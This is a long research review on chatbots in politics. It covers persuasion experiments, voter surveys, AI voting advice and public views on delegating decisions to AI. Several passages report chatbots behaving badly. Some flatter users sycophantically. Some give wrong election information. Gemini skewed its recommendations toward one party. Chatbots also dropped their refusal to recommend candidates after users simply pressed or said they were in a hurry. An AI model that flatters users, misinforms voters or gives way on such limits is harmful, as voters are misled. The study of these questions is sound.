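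On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot's approach as less acceptable than the human's by nearly 0.6 points in both countries, and they judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly. They also preferred the human when the campaign only offered information and did not openly try to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think many people see a machine as the wrong kind of participant in politics. However, their participants were no less willing to talk to the chatbot, and none of them actually talked to it. A person could object to a campaign chatbot and still be persuaded by it.

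This fits Lu and colleagues' results if people judge an AI partly by whose purposes it serves. Ana might welcome a chatbot's case against her view of the minimum wage if she asked for it, but resent the same case from a chatbot sent by a business lobby. The penalty also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. Goel makes a similar point, that a human name can make an AI's messages more persuasive.

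### How people follow politicians

Voters have always taken views from other people, so the influence of an AI's name should be compared with that of a politician's. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports two field experiments with American state legislators. Eight legislators took part, according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). They sent letters about their position on an issue to constituents who were likely to disagree with them. Some letters stated the position very briefly, and others justified it in detail.

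The Benton Institute's *How politicians change voters' minds* reports that constituents who received a letter from their state legislator moved toward the legislator's position, and that a longer argument did not persuade them more. It concludes that the legislators persuaded people simply by holding the position. Constituents also did not think less of legislators who disagreed with them. The study applies the reasons test to real politics, and the result looks like deference. This is especially surprising because many voters barely know who their state legislator is.

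Barber and Pope (2019) studied a much more famous source, Donald Trump. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so the researchers could truthfully tell some voters that he supported the liberal side and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard he held. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him.

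Much of the politicians' influence, then, came from their names, and their arguments added little, whereas naming the AI as the source added little to the effect of its arguments. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the legislators' shorter letters gave little more than a position, while the AI in the label experiments always argued its case. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people only an AI's verdict on a policy, without arguments, and see how many adopt it.

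Party labels don't always matter, either. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, 3,231 people in the United States and the UK read counterarguments to their view on an important issue. Evidence and a respectful tone made them more open to other views, but whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or another made no significant difference. People may follow their party's leaders without giving much weight to what an ordinary supporter thinks.

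Suppose Ana's party opposes the minimum-wage measure, while a panel of economists and a chatbot both support it. Several experiments cover part of her situation. *Artificial Influence?* compared an AI with an expert but included no party. The 2023 experiment on party leaders set the leaders' positions against arguments but did not name an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison linked an AI to a party, but the party took no position of its own. To learn whom Ana would follow, researchers would need to give people conflicting verdicts from all three sources, with and without reasons.

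### Conditions for yielding to an AI

Perceived neutrality has the best evidence behind it. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that an AI persuades less when people think it favours the other party. There is weaker evidence that a reputation for neutrality gives an AI more influence than a human would have. Lu and colleagues' ratings are consistent with this, but in *Artificial Influence?* the people who saw AI as objective and knowledgeable were not especially swayed when AI was named as the source.

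People without firm opinions are probably easier to persuade, but it is untested whether they are also more likely to defer to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues used obscure proposals and found that naming the AI as the source made no detectable difference. Ballot and colleagues argue that sources matter more when people care about a topic. Settling this would take an experiment that varies both the named source and how strongly people already feel.

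It is mainly the research on Trump that suggests people who know little are more likely to defer. Two AI experiments tested for a similar pattern and didn't find it. Prior knowledge did not change the effect of the label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, or the effect of the warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. However, both experiments relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, which may be inaccurate.

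No one has tested whether deference to AI depends on the absence of an opposing party cue. In the 2023 experiment, arguments were no less persuasive when a party leader disagreed with them, and the same might be true of an AI's arguments. A verdict without arguments might lose influence, because Ana would then only be choosing whether to trust the chatbot or the party leader. She probably knows where her party stands on the minimum wage, but the chatbot may be the only source she has heard from on an obscure ballot measure.

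## What happens when people consult chatbots about politics in ordinary life?

Voters who ask a chatbot about their ballot choose the question themselves, and usually nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade them. Chatbots built to persuade may therefore have larger effects in experiments than ordinary chatbots have on these voters. The effect on the wider public also depends on how many people ask.

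### Who asks, and what about

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The true figure may be lower, because only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

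American figures are similar. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) surveyed 2,954 people in October 2025 and found that about two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. Only a third of that group said they had used a chatbot to find out about politics, so roughly 7% of Americans sought political information this way in a given week. The others apparently came across it while doing something else.

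In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates in that year's midterms (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). The share was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65. Many more (62%) expected to use Google Search, which often displays an AI-written summary above its results, so some voters will read an AI's answer without choosing to ask for one.

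Only 9% of voters who were undecided between the parties expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. If people without firm opinions are the easiest to persuade, the voters a chatbot could influence most may be the least likely to use one. Undecided voters were also less likely than other voters to use any of the other sources in the poll.

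Few people say they trust what chatbots tell them about politics. In Shin's survey, 12% trusted this information at least most of the time and more than half almost never did. People who have used chatbots for politics are much more positive. In the UK survey, 87% of them found the answers accurate and 62% considered the chatbot politically neutral.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and classified 3.9% as political, using a broad definition that includes questions about courts, benefits and official forms. In 64.7% of the political messages, people wanted information or an explanation. In 13.0% they asked for help with writing, and in 11.8% they asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. They expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9.4%.

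Elections make up a small part of people's political conversations with chatbots. In the largest of Zu's three collections, 3.3% of conversations were political and 4.8% of those were about elections and voting, which is about one in 630 of all conversations. The people in these collections had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that people asked who or what to vote for in an even smaller share of US Claude conversations, about 0.01% in late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). These small shares are compatible with the surveys. Someone who has 500 conversations a year and asks about the ballot in one of them has consulted a chatbot about the election, but that conversation is only 0.2% of their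 total. The Claude sample was also taken more than a month before election day, and someone who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates hasn't asked whom to vote for.

### Handing over the research

Interviews with voters suggest that many give the chatbot their values and ask it to work out how they should vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He said he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's movement. ChatGPT responded that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose.

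Others wanted a quicker answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for progressive voter guides and strategic options, it recommended the sitting mayor as the best way to stop a Republican. A man in Baltimore said his research took one hour with Claude, including checking some of the links, compared with about 20 hours at the previous election. A Californian facing 61 candidates for governor filled in his ballot in under half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done."

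These voters seem to have taken facts from the chatbot and made the value judgments themselves, as Ana could in the minimum-wage example. That may be a sensible use of their time. Yamil Velez, who has run several experiments on AI persuasion, told The New York Times that people should consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at a county office.

But it is hard to delegate research to a chatbot without also delegating some of the judgement. A man in Georgia asked ChatGPT which candidate for governor was the most libertarian, and it picked one based on their voting records. To do that, a chatbot has to decide how much weight to give a vote on taxes relative to a vote on policing, and libertarians disagree about that. He then wondered whether everything it told him was correct, but checking the facts would not have shown him how it weighed the votes.

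### Learning from a chatbot or a search engine

Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

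Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. The gain was 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. This rules out a very large difference, but chatbots could still be anywhere from about a third worse than search to about 50% better. People using chatbots finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search.

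After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. Again, the change was about the same whether they used a search engine or a chatbot. Without the search group, the chatbots would have appeared to push people to the left. Measuring how a chatbot changes opinions in ordinary use therefore requires knowing what the same people would have concluded from another source.

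In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version affected belief in true and false statements differently from ordinary GPT-4o. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so if it moved some people toward the truth and others away from it, the effects could have cancelled out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the large effects of chatbots told to persuade.

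Most chatbots in these experiments lacked live web search, and search engines have since added AI summaries, so the comparison between the two is dated. Velez said that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use a search engine instead of a chatbot, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

Chatbots still make mistakes about elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes Bot Mutiny's study of 151,872 answers about the midterms from seven AI tools. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the October answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong on about a third of such questions and ChatGPT on about a tenth. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive,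 because the researchers collected some answers through a connection meant for software developers. The researchers replied that they had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found a similar spread, with the share of fully accurate and complete answers ranging from 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 61% for Muse Spark. Error rates were higher on broader questions. In a study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Voters who rely on a false claim about a candidate's record probably won't find out that the chatbot was wrong, as they would if it caused them to miss a registration deadline.

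### Echoing the user

A chatbot that only agreed with its users might make their views more extreme, but it wouldn't change which side they were on. David Rand told The New York Times that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, told NPR that people may leave such a conversation "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

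In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Most were economic, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. A few were closer to politics. In one, people rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

Participants read about a decision and said which way they leaned. They then decided alone, talked with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, which would grow if the chatbot made everyone more extreme.

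The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. Yet talking with it narrowed the gap between the ratings of people with opposing leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Suppose people leaning toward the inflation policy would rate it 65 out of 100 on their own, people leaning against it would rate it 35, and the standard deviation is 25. A conversation with the chatbot would narrow the gap from 30 points to 24.5.

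Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot reduced the convergence but still left people no further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

This is probably because a biased adviser can still be informative. If 62% of the considerations a chatbot raises favour a person's side, 38% don't, and some of those may be new to them. People who use AI often may also expect flattery and discount it. Two results fit this explanation. The gap shrank more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations, and among people who used AI at least weekly. Both are only correlations, though, and people who already had doubts may have asked for the other side.

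The results partly supported Batista's worry about confidence. People felt surer of their decisions after talking with the ordinary chatbot, but they also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

Political opinions may be harder to change than choices about savings or lotteries, because people don't take cues from a party on how to invest. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes towards four highly polarised political issues. Chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic, or to challenge the user, sometimes did have an effect. Ordinary chatbots may therefore leave people's views on divisive issues unchanged.

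What a user writes first affects which arguments the chatbot raises, and those arguments can then change what the user thinks. But in Zu's largest collection, users stated an explicit opinion in only 8.2% of political conversations, so the chatbot usually had little to agree with. Someone who asks "what does Measure 4 do?" has not revealed a view, although the wording of a question can hint at one, and a chatbot may have a record of earlier conversations.

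### Leading the user on unfamiliar questions

The information a chatbot finds and selects may matter more than its tone. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested both in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants got AI search results that favoured or opposed this voting system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own.

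People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. This suggests that an AI is more likely to repeat its users' opinions on familiar issues and to shape them on unfamiliar ones, especially obscure ballot measures, where users have no opinion for it to repeat and little knowledge to check its claims against.

The experiment also offers a hint of deference. Slanted information had more influence on people who believed that machines are generally more objective or accurate than humans, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. However, people with more trust in AI were less influenced by the slant, which is hard to reconcile with simple deference. The experiment did not assign these attitudes at random, so people who held them may have differed in other ways, such as how much they used AI.

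Outside experiments, chatbots can give one-sided information even if nobody intended it. Velez thinks current chatbots favour candidates who are often in the local press and on social media, because their positions are easier to find. In response, some campaigns now publish more material in formats chatbots tend to pick up, such as bullet points. A developer's training choices can also add a slant that users can't easily detect.

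### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters used automated advice long before chatbots. In a voting advice application, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, people answer questions about policy and see which parties agree with them most. These applications usually publish their method, but their users tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) examined whether an ordinary chatbot could do the same for a wider public.

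They took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for. They scored the match between a voter and a party with a formula:

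match = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between the voter's position and the party's)

A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement makes the score more negative. Suppose a voter cares most about immigration (importance 5), then taxes (3) and climate (2). Party A is 2 points away from her on immigration and 1 point away on each of the others, so it scores −(10 + 3 + 2) = −15. Party B is 1 point away on immigration, 3 on taxes and 4 on climate, so it scores −(5 + 9 + 8) = −22. The formula therefore recommends Party A, although an adviser that considered only her most important issue would recommend Party B.

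For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party that matched them better than the one they had voted for. For about a third it recommended the same party, and for about 12% it recommended a worse match. The improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's top choice for just under 70% of people.

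But its mistakes were lopsided. The table compares how often each method recommended two of the parties with how people said they had voted.

| Party | Actual vote in the survey | Formula | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | Just under 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Die Linke (far left) | – | 5% | Under 2% |

Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that is difficult to place on the left-right scale. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula matched with another party on the right. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people the formula matched with Die Linke.

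Atkinson and Saproza can't say why. Gemini may have been trained on much more text about the AfD, or it may have placed the mainstream conservatives closer to the centre on immigration than the experts behind the formula did. It may also have given extra weight to a voter's most important issue, as in the example of Party B. A voter who received the recommendation couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

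The better matches are also limited evidence of better advice, because the score covers three issues and people choose parties for many other reasons. Someone who agrees with the AfD on immigration but thinks it is a danger to democracy would count as having gained from a recommendation to vote for it. Nobody in this study received the advice, so the study doesn't show whether voters would follow it.

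The Dutch data protection authority warned voters in 2025 about relying on chatbots for voting advice. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that American developers have tried, with mixed success, to stop their chatbots from recommending any candidate (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Bot Mutiny describes how NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living.

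All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts, often just a remark that the voter was in a hurry, four of them gave both the liberal and the conservative voter lists of candidates to consider. Only Google's Gemini kept refusing. OpenAI replied that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. But some of the voters The New York Times interviewed got past refusals in much the same way without trying to test anything.

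None of the chatbots gave the independent a list. This suggests that the lists mostly reflected what the voters had revealed about their politics. If so, the chatbots were helping partisans find their own side's candidates, which could change votes in little-known races but is unlikely to win anyone over to the other side.

### Where is the effect on elections?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuades people in experiments but almost nowhere else. Unlike study participants, voters have not agreed to pay attention and can close the window or delete the message. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found in their eight-week experiment supports this view.

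Tadepalli's most direct evidence comes from campaigns that used AI chatbots to text voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns load these chatbots with approved material and use them to hold up to thousands of conversations a day. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved 8 points toward the candidate, average opinion among the targeted voters would move only 0.14 points.

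The low response rate is good evidence that such campaigns reach few people, but weaker evidence about persuasion, because it doesn't show whether the people who did respond were persuaded. It would also help to know how many voters reply to texts from human volunteers. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry think political texts are an annoying and limited tool that AI won't improve.

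The election result is much harder to interpret. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races.

Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, such as a mistaken guess about who will turn out. If the advertisements had gained Republicans half a point, nobody could have seen it in the results. An advertisement made with AI also can't answer a voter's objections, so its failure would reveal little about conversations with chatbots.

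Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China and Iran. Here too, AI made messages easier to produce but did not get people to read them. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

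These cases all differ from that of a voter who opens a chatbot and asks for help. She has given it her attention, she chose the topic, and she probably doesn't see it as working for a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people object to being approached by a campaign's chatbot, which is a reason to expect campaign texts to have less effect than advice people seek out. Tadepalli's evidence therefore counts against the idea that campaigns can already use AI to persuade large numbers of voters, but it doesn't show how chatbots affect the voters who consult them.

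There is little direct evidence on this question. In the UK survey, 47% of people who had used chatbots for political information said doing so had influenced their perspective, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. A better test would be to encourage a random half of a large group of voters to consult a chatbot before an election, then compare how the two halves voted.

### From individual voters to public opinion

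A simple calculation shows how large the overall effect could be:

change in average opinion = share who consult × size of the shift × (share pushed one way − share pushed the other way)

If 15% of voters consult a chatbot and all of them move 3 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, average opinion moves by 0.15 × 3, or 0.45 points. The 3-point shift is an assumption, since nobody has measured the effect of ordinary political use. The 15% is the share of voters who expected to consult one in May 2026, and the real share may have been different.

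Chatbots' net effect is smaller when they influence people in opposite directions. Among the UK chatbot users who said they had been influenced, 63% reported a liberal influence and 37% a conservative one. The table shows the net effect under that split and some others.

| Share who consult | Size of shift | Direction | Change in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 points | All one way | 0.45 points |
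| 15% | 3 points | 63% one way, 37% the other | 0.12 points |
| 15% | 3 points | Evenly split | 0 |
| 15% | 10 points | All one way | 1.5 points |

A sycophantic chatbot would produce something like the third row, because it would push people on each side further toward their own side. Many individual opinions could then change without changing the average. The fourth row is closer to a worst case for an obscure ballot measure, since chatbots instructed to persuade have produced shifts of 10 points.

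A consistent lean could change vote shares, as the German results show. If a random 15% of those voters had followed Gemini's advice completely, the AfD's share would have risen from about 15% to 17.1%. Following the formula instead would have raised it to 15.6%, so Gemini's departure from the formula would account for 1.5 points of the increase. Real voters would follow the advice less faithfully, and many would refuse to vote for the AfD whatever a chatbot recommended.

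Chatbots could have larger effects in ordinary use than the experiments on persuasion suggest, for two reasons. Much of the effect in those experiments faded within weeks, but several of the voters in The New York Times's report consulted a chatbot with the ballot in front of them, which left almost no time for the effect to fade. People also recommend chatbots to others, as a psychotherapist in Los Angeles did when he was so pleased with ChatGPT's help that he posted a video encouraging other voters to use it.

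The calculation matters most for minor offices, where many voters recognise none of the names. A chatbot doesn't have to overcome existing opinions in these races, and a few hundred votes can decide the result. If it gave every user the same list, even a small share of voters could be enough to elect the people on it. But Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a chatbot's answers can differ between users. The researchers tracking those differences think it is too early to conclude whether they add up to a systematic bias.

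## Would citizens let an AI make political decisions?

Surveys on whether people want to delegate political decisions to an AI seem to contradict each other, even when the same organisation runs them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In 2026 the organization asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them, while 49.7% chose to decide themselves with an AI that would help them understand the issues.

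### Comparison, ability and authority

The 58% figure compares chatbots with politicians, so it depends on how people feel about both. Someone could trust a chatbot more than their representative but have little trust in either, rating the chatbot 3 out of 7 and the representative 2. A YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults in July 2026 shows how much answers depend on whom AI is compared with. When asked whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse. Compared with Donald Trump, 52% said better and 19% said worse, and the figures for Joe Biden were similar (51% and 17%).

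The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6% of people think an AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected politicians, about ten times the share who would choose to have it decide. These views are consistent, since someone can believe an AI would decide better and still not want to give it that power.

People also rate AI's abilities differently depending on the task. In YouGov's poll, 44% said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, and 18% said it was worse. Opinion was more evenly divided on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and more people thought AI was worse than humans at creativity (37%) than thought it was better (25%). YouGov did not ask about weighing one group's interests against another's, which is the part of Ana's minimum-wage vote that facts can't settle.

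The Collective Intelligence Project separated ability from authority by asking people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. About a third did not rule out AI rule-making, though some of them may have been unsure. That is still far more than 3.7%, probably because people choosing their favourite arrangement can reject one they would tolerate.

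Many people seem to object to handing the decision to anyone, since only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected by it. Making AI more accurate would not address that objection.

For decisions on spending local taxes, more respondents wanted help from an AI (47.8%) than from a person (28.0%). They were less comfortable with an AI taking over more of the citizen's role. 30.6% would let it generate their arguments, 26.6% would let it represent those arguments, and 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place.

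These figures don't represent the world's population, and the Collective Intelligence Project says that its results are not a nationally representative poll. It recruited the 2026 participants online, 67% of them were under 35, and they tended to be urban and comfortable with technology. They probably use chatbots more than average, so the 58% may overstate how favorably the wider public compares chatbots with politicians. Few of the Americans in Shin's survey trusted what chatbots told them about politics. The Project's young sample is less likely to explain the low support for delegation, because young people tend to be more open to AI in politics than older people.

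In the 2025 surveys, 55% of participants trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Part of the gap may come from the wording. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants judged chatbots on whether they act in the participant's best interests, and companies on whether they do what is right. A chatbot could serve its users well while its maker behaved badly in other ways. However, this distinction is hard to maintain for political decisions, because the company determines how the chatbot behaves.

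### Replacing politicians

Pollsters were asking about AI replacing politicians before most people had used a chatbot. IE University in Spain surveyed Europeans in 2019 (*One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*) and returned to the subject in 2021 and again in *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* (2024). Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in the UK and Japan for *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), and Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) covers young American voters. The answers vary widely, as the table shows.

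| Survey | People asked | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Eight European countries | An AI makes important decisions about running the country | 25% would prefer it |
| IE University, 2021 | 11 countries in and outside Europe | An AI takes over some seats in parliament | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, 2024 | Europeans under 35 | An AI app votes for candidates on their behalf | 34% would trust it |
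| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | 990 people in the UK | AI or robots take decisions for politicians | Average support 1.40 out of 5 |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | 2,117 people in Japan | AI or robots take decisions for politicians | Average support 2.21 out of 5 |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | An advanced AI controls most policy decisions | 41% support, 49% oppose |

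The 2019 and 2021 surveys asked Europeans different questions, so the apparent doubling of support may not be a real increase. NBC Washington reports that the 2021 survey asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. König (2022) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that people who agreed may have mainly wanted a smaller parliament. British support did not rise. About one in three people favoured AI decisions in 2019, and IE University found that 31% favoured AI parliamentarians in 2021.

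Support was much lower in Britain when Pickering and colleagues asked more plainly about AI or robots taking decisions for politicians. Nearly four in five British respondents chose "do not support at all". Japanese respondents were less hostile, but most were also negative.

People in both countries preferred AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, but support for it was low, averaging 2.12 out of 5 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, both below the midpoint of 3. AI assistance was popular in the Global Dialogues, possibly because those participants were choosing help for themselves. A voter may like using AI to inform her own views without wanting her representative to rely on the same software.

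The American poll found much more support for delegation, and its wording may be one reason. Before answering, respondents read that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials and politicians. The question also asked them to assume that AI would continue to improve, and it mentioned no risks. The poll was sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. In its press release, the Heartland Institute (2025) called the results "shocking" and noted that 55% of self-identified conservatives were in favour.

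Respondents gave similar answers to two even more drastic proposals, with 36% supporting an AI with authority to determine individual rights and 35% supporting an AI in control of the world's largest militaries. Some may have been expressing a general feeling about AI or government rather than judging each proposal. The respondents' youth alone can't explain why support was so much higher than in the Global Dialogues, because most of those participants were young too.

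### Does distrust of government lead people to prefer AI?

Diego Rubio, who directed the IE University research centre behind the 2019 survey, said the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. If so, the people who trust government least should be the most willing to let an AI make political decisions.

Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government from 1 to 7 in the UK and Japan, and compared people of similar age, sex, education and political outlook. In Japan, each extra point of trust went with 0.05 points more support for AI taking politicians' decisions, so people with the most trust were about 0.3 points more supportive than people with the least. In the UK there was no clear relationship. In both countries, trust in government did predict support for AI that assists politicians. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen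 and Sunahara, 2026) found that it also predicted support for AI in administrative work.

A likely reason is that the government would choose the AI and set its goals. People who think their government is dishonest have little reason to trust the AI it chooses. König found something similar in a German survey among populists, who distrust political elites but also appeared to oppose AI in political decision-making.

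Distrust of a particular person in power can have the opposite effect. *Ad Machina* reports a 2024 experiment with about 2,500 Americans on whether an AI should set interest rates in place of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump first appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. People were more willing to delegate to an AI when they read that a president from the other party had appointed him. Among those whose view of Powell's allegiance changed as a result, support for delegation rose by more than 45%.

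This is stronger evidence about causes than the surveys offer, because the researchers assigned the information at random. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. After a reminder about the racial make-up of the local police, Black Americans supported automated traffic cameras more than white Americans did. In both cases, people could see the machine as a replacement for someone they expected to be biased against them.

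General distrust of government is therefore a poor predictor of support for delegating decisions to AI, but people can become more supportive when their political opponents are in power. That added support might not last. A voter might want an AI to set the minimum wage while the other party runs her state, then change her mind when her own party wins.

Support for AI in politics also varies with what people think democracy is for. König found that Germans who were more committed to liberal democracy, with its competing views and open challenges to decisions, were less willing to accept AI in high-level politics. Support was higher among people who thought any method was fine if it gave citizens what they wanted. Surprisingly, people who believed experts should govern were no more supportive of AI.

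### Accuracy, oversight and the right to appeal

Governments already use algorithms for decisions that are less political than passing laws, such as which tax returns to audit. Sidhu and colleagues asked 16,911 people in 16 countries which of eight reasons they would accept for replacing human decision-makers with algorithms for such decisions. On average, people accepted 4.44 of the eight. Reducing fraud was acceptable to 64% and saving time to 47%. Opinion was polarised, with 19% of people accepting every reason and 19% accepting none. People on the right were more receptive to arguments about efficiency, and people on the left to arguments about fairness.

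People are more willing to accept AI systems that are more accurate. Sidhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more when they knew it was more accurate. Pickering and colleagues (2025) describe another experiment, in which people in the UK chose between versions of AI-based public services. They preferred services that were highly accurate, transparent and easy to appeal, and support fell when private companies were involved.

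But better results don't always make up for the lack of a human decision-maker. In a German experiment on decisions by the European Union, people tended to see algorithms as illegitimate when they decided alone, and less so when they decided jointly with humans. König interprets this experiment as showing that people may find AI unacceptable even if it produces better outcomes. Pickering and colleagues cite British surveys in which people strongly preferred an official to make the final decision after an AI had analysed the information or made a recommendation. Li and colleagues similarly found that people accept AI less readily when it acts with little human involvement.

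A human with the final say may still have little influence. Pickering and colleagues point to research on officials who defer uncritically to algorithms. If an official approves every recommendation, the AI is in practice making the decisions, even though citizens formally have the arrangement they prefer.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn about the drawbacks of delegation. Their 1,198 UK participants read descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had an AI doing it with clear benefits. A further group of descriptions added one of three problems to the benefits:

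- The state would lose the skills to manage without the AI.
- Nobody could properly see how the AI reached its decisions.
- People would find it hard to challenge the AI's decisions.

With only the benefits, AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also strengthened people's sense of losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. Adding any of the problems raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

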